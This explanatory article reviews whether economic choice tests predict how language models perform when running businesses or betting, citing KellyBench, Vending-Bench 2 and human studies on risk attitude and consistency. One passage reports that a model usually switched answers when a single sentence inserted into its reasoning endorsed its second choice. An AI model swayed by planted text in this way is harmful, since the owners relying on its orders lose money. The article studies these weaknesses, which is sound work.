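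The written reasoning also strongly affected the action. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice. One wrong sentence in an agent's reasoning could therefore lead to a bad order.

KellyBench shows the same problem with money at stake. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's rule, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote code for the rule and never used it to place a bet. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of Kelly's amount, a common precaution against errors in the estimated odds. Its betting program never called the function because the model kept formatting its tool calls incorrectly. Some of the failure to apply the rule therefore comes from trouble with the software, which a better harness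 might fix.

In other cases the instructions may have been responsible. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its apparent advantage in a Burnley match was implausible, then followed its forecasting model anyway. The prompt had told the agents to follow a rule-based strategy and threatened to ban them if they didn't.

Extra knowledge didn't help Opus 4.6 either. When Grady and colleagues gave it more than 30 research papers on betting and forecasting, it ended with less money on average. It did better in three other runs, when it could see the list of good practices that experts had written to grade its strategy. With only three runs in each condition, this is weak evidence that a specific checklist is more useful than background reading.

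Economic choice tests tend to miss these problems because the model calculates and chooses in the same short reply. In a business, a model may work out the right order on Monday but not place it until Friday, after dozens of other messages.

### Do laboratory choices predict what people do?

Economists have studied the same question in people for decades, and they have far more data. In *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) tested 1,122 members of a representative Dutch panel. Each person completed one of five common measures of risk attitude, which ranged from a simple question about willingness to take risks to a long series of lotteries.

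The measures were related to the portfolios, insurance policies and mortgages people chose in other laboratory tasks, but not to the risks they took in real investments, insurance and employment. The more complex measures predicted the laboratory choices less well than the simple ones.

Earlier results were mixed. Charness and colleagues cite studies that linked self-reported willingness to take risks to self-employment and owning shares. In a study of farmers, choices in an investment game were related to buying fertiliser but not to growing cash crops.

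Consistency seems to predict wealth better than risk attitude does. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budget problems and scored their choices with the CCEI, a consistency index that other researchers later used on language models. Among people with similar income, education and occupation, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth.

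These findings are compatible because a risk attitude is a preference, while consistency is closer to a skill. Cautious and bold people can both manage money well, but people whose choices contradict each other are more likely to waste it. If the same is true of models, a model's certainty equivalent should predict its profit poorly, and the number of contradictions in its choices should predict it better.

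Even for people, the link between consistency and wealth doesn't show that one causes the other. Nitsch et al. (2022) also argue that researchers have used consistency scores to measure a person's rationality without checking carefully enough that the scores are valid.

There is less reason to expect CCEI scores to predict wealth among leading models than among people, because nearly all of these models score at the maximum, while human scores varied enough to separate careful people from careless ones. Differences in basic record-keeping may also explain much of the variation in wealth among models, though they probably explain little of it among people, since most adults can remember that they placed an order yesterday.

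### What choice batteries can screen for

Economic choice tests measure some abilities that a business needs. The evidence is strongest for calculating from stated numbers, which improves clearly with reasoning training. The tests also show whether a model stays consistent when the order or wording of the options changes. Questions like those in STEER-ME test whether it recognises the type of problem, such as whether it must find the cheapest bundle of goods or the most satisfying one.

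Economic choice tests give the model a decision to make, along with the options and their odds, and test only which option it chooses. When running a business, the model first has to notice that a decision is needed, find the options and estimate the odds. After choosing, it has to carry out the decision, check the result and change course if something has gone wrong.

That middle step can still ruin a business, which is the best reason to keep using choice batteries to screen for basic faults. These include Qwen3-4B's tendency to set a lower price when selling an object than when buying it, and circular preferences, which a money pump can exploit. A few hundred short questions can reveal such faults and cost much less than simulating a year of trading.

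Tests of single choices are more useful for rejecting models than for ranking them. A developer who chose GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Opus 5 for its steadier answers would have picked the model that earned less in Vending-Bench 2. But a developer could reasonably reject a model that reverses its choice whenever two suppliers swap places in a list, because no owner would want that.

Scoring against a risk-neutral benchmark would fail a bettor who stakes 20% of their money on the coin that wins 60% of the time and pass one who stakes everything. Testers could instead describe the whole game, tell the model whether the owner wants the highest average payoff or steady growth, and ask how much it would stake in each round.
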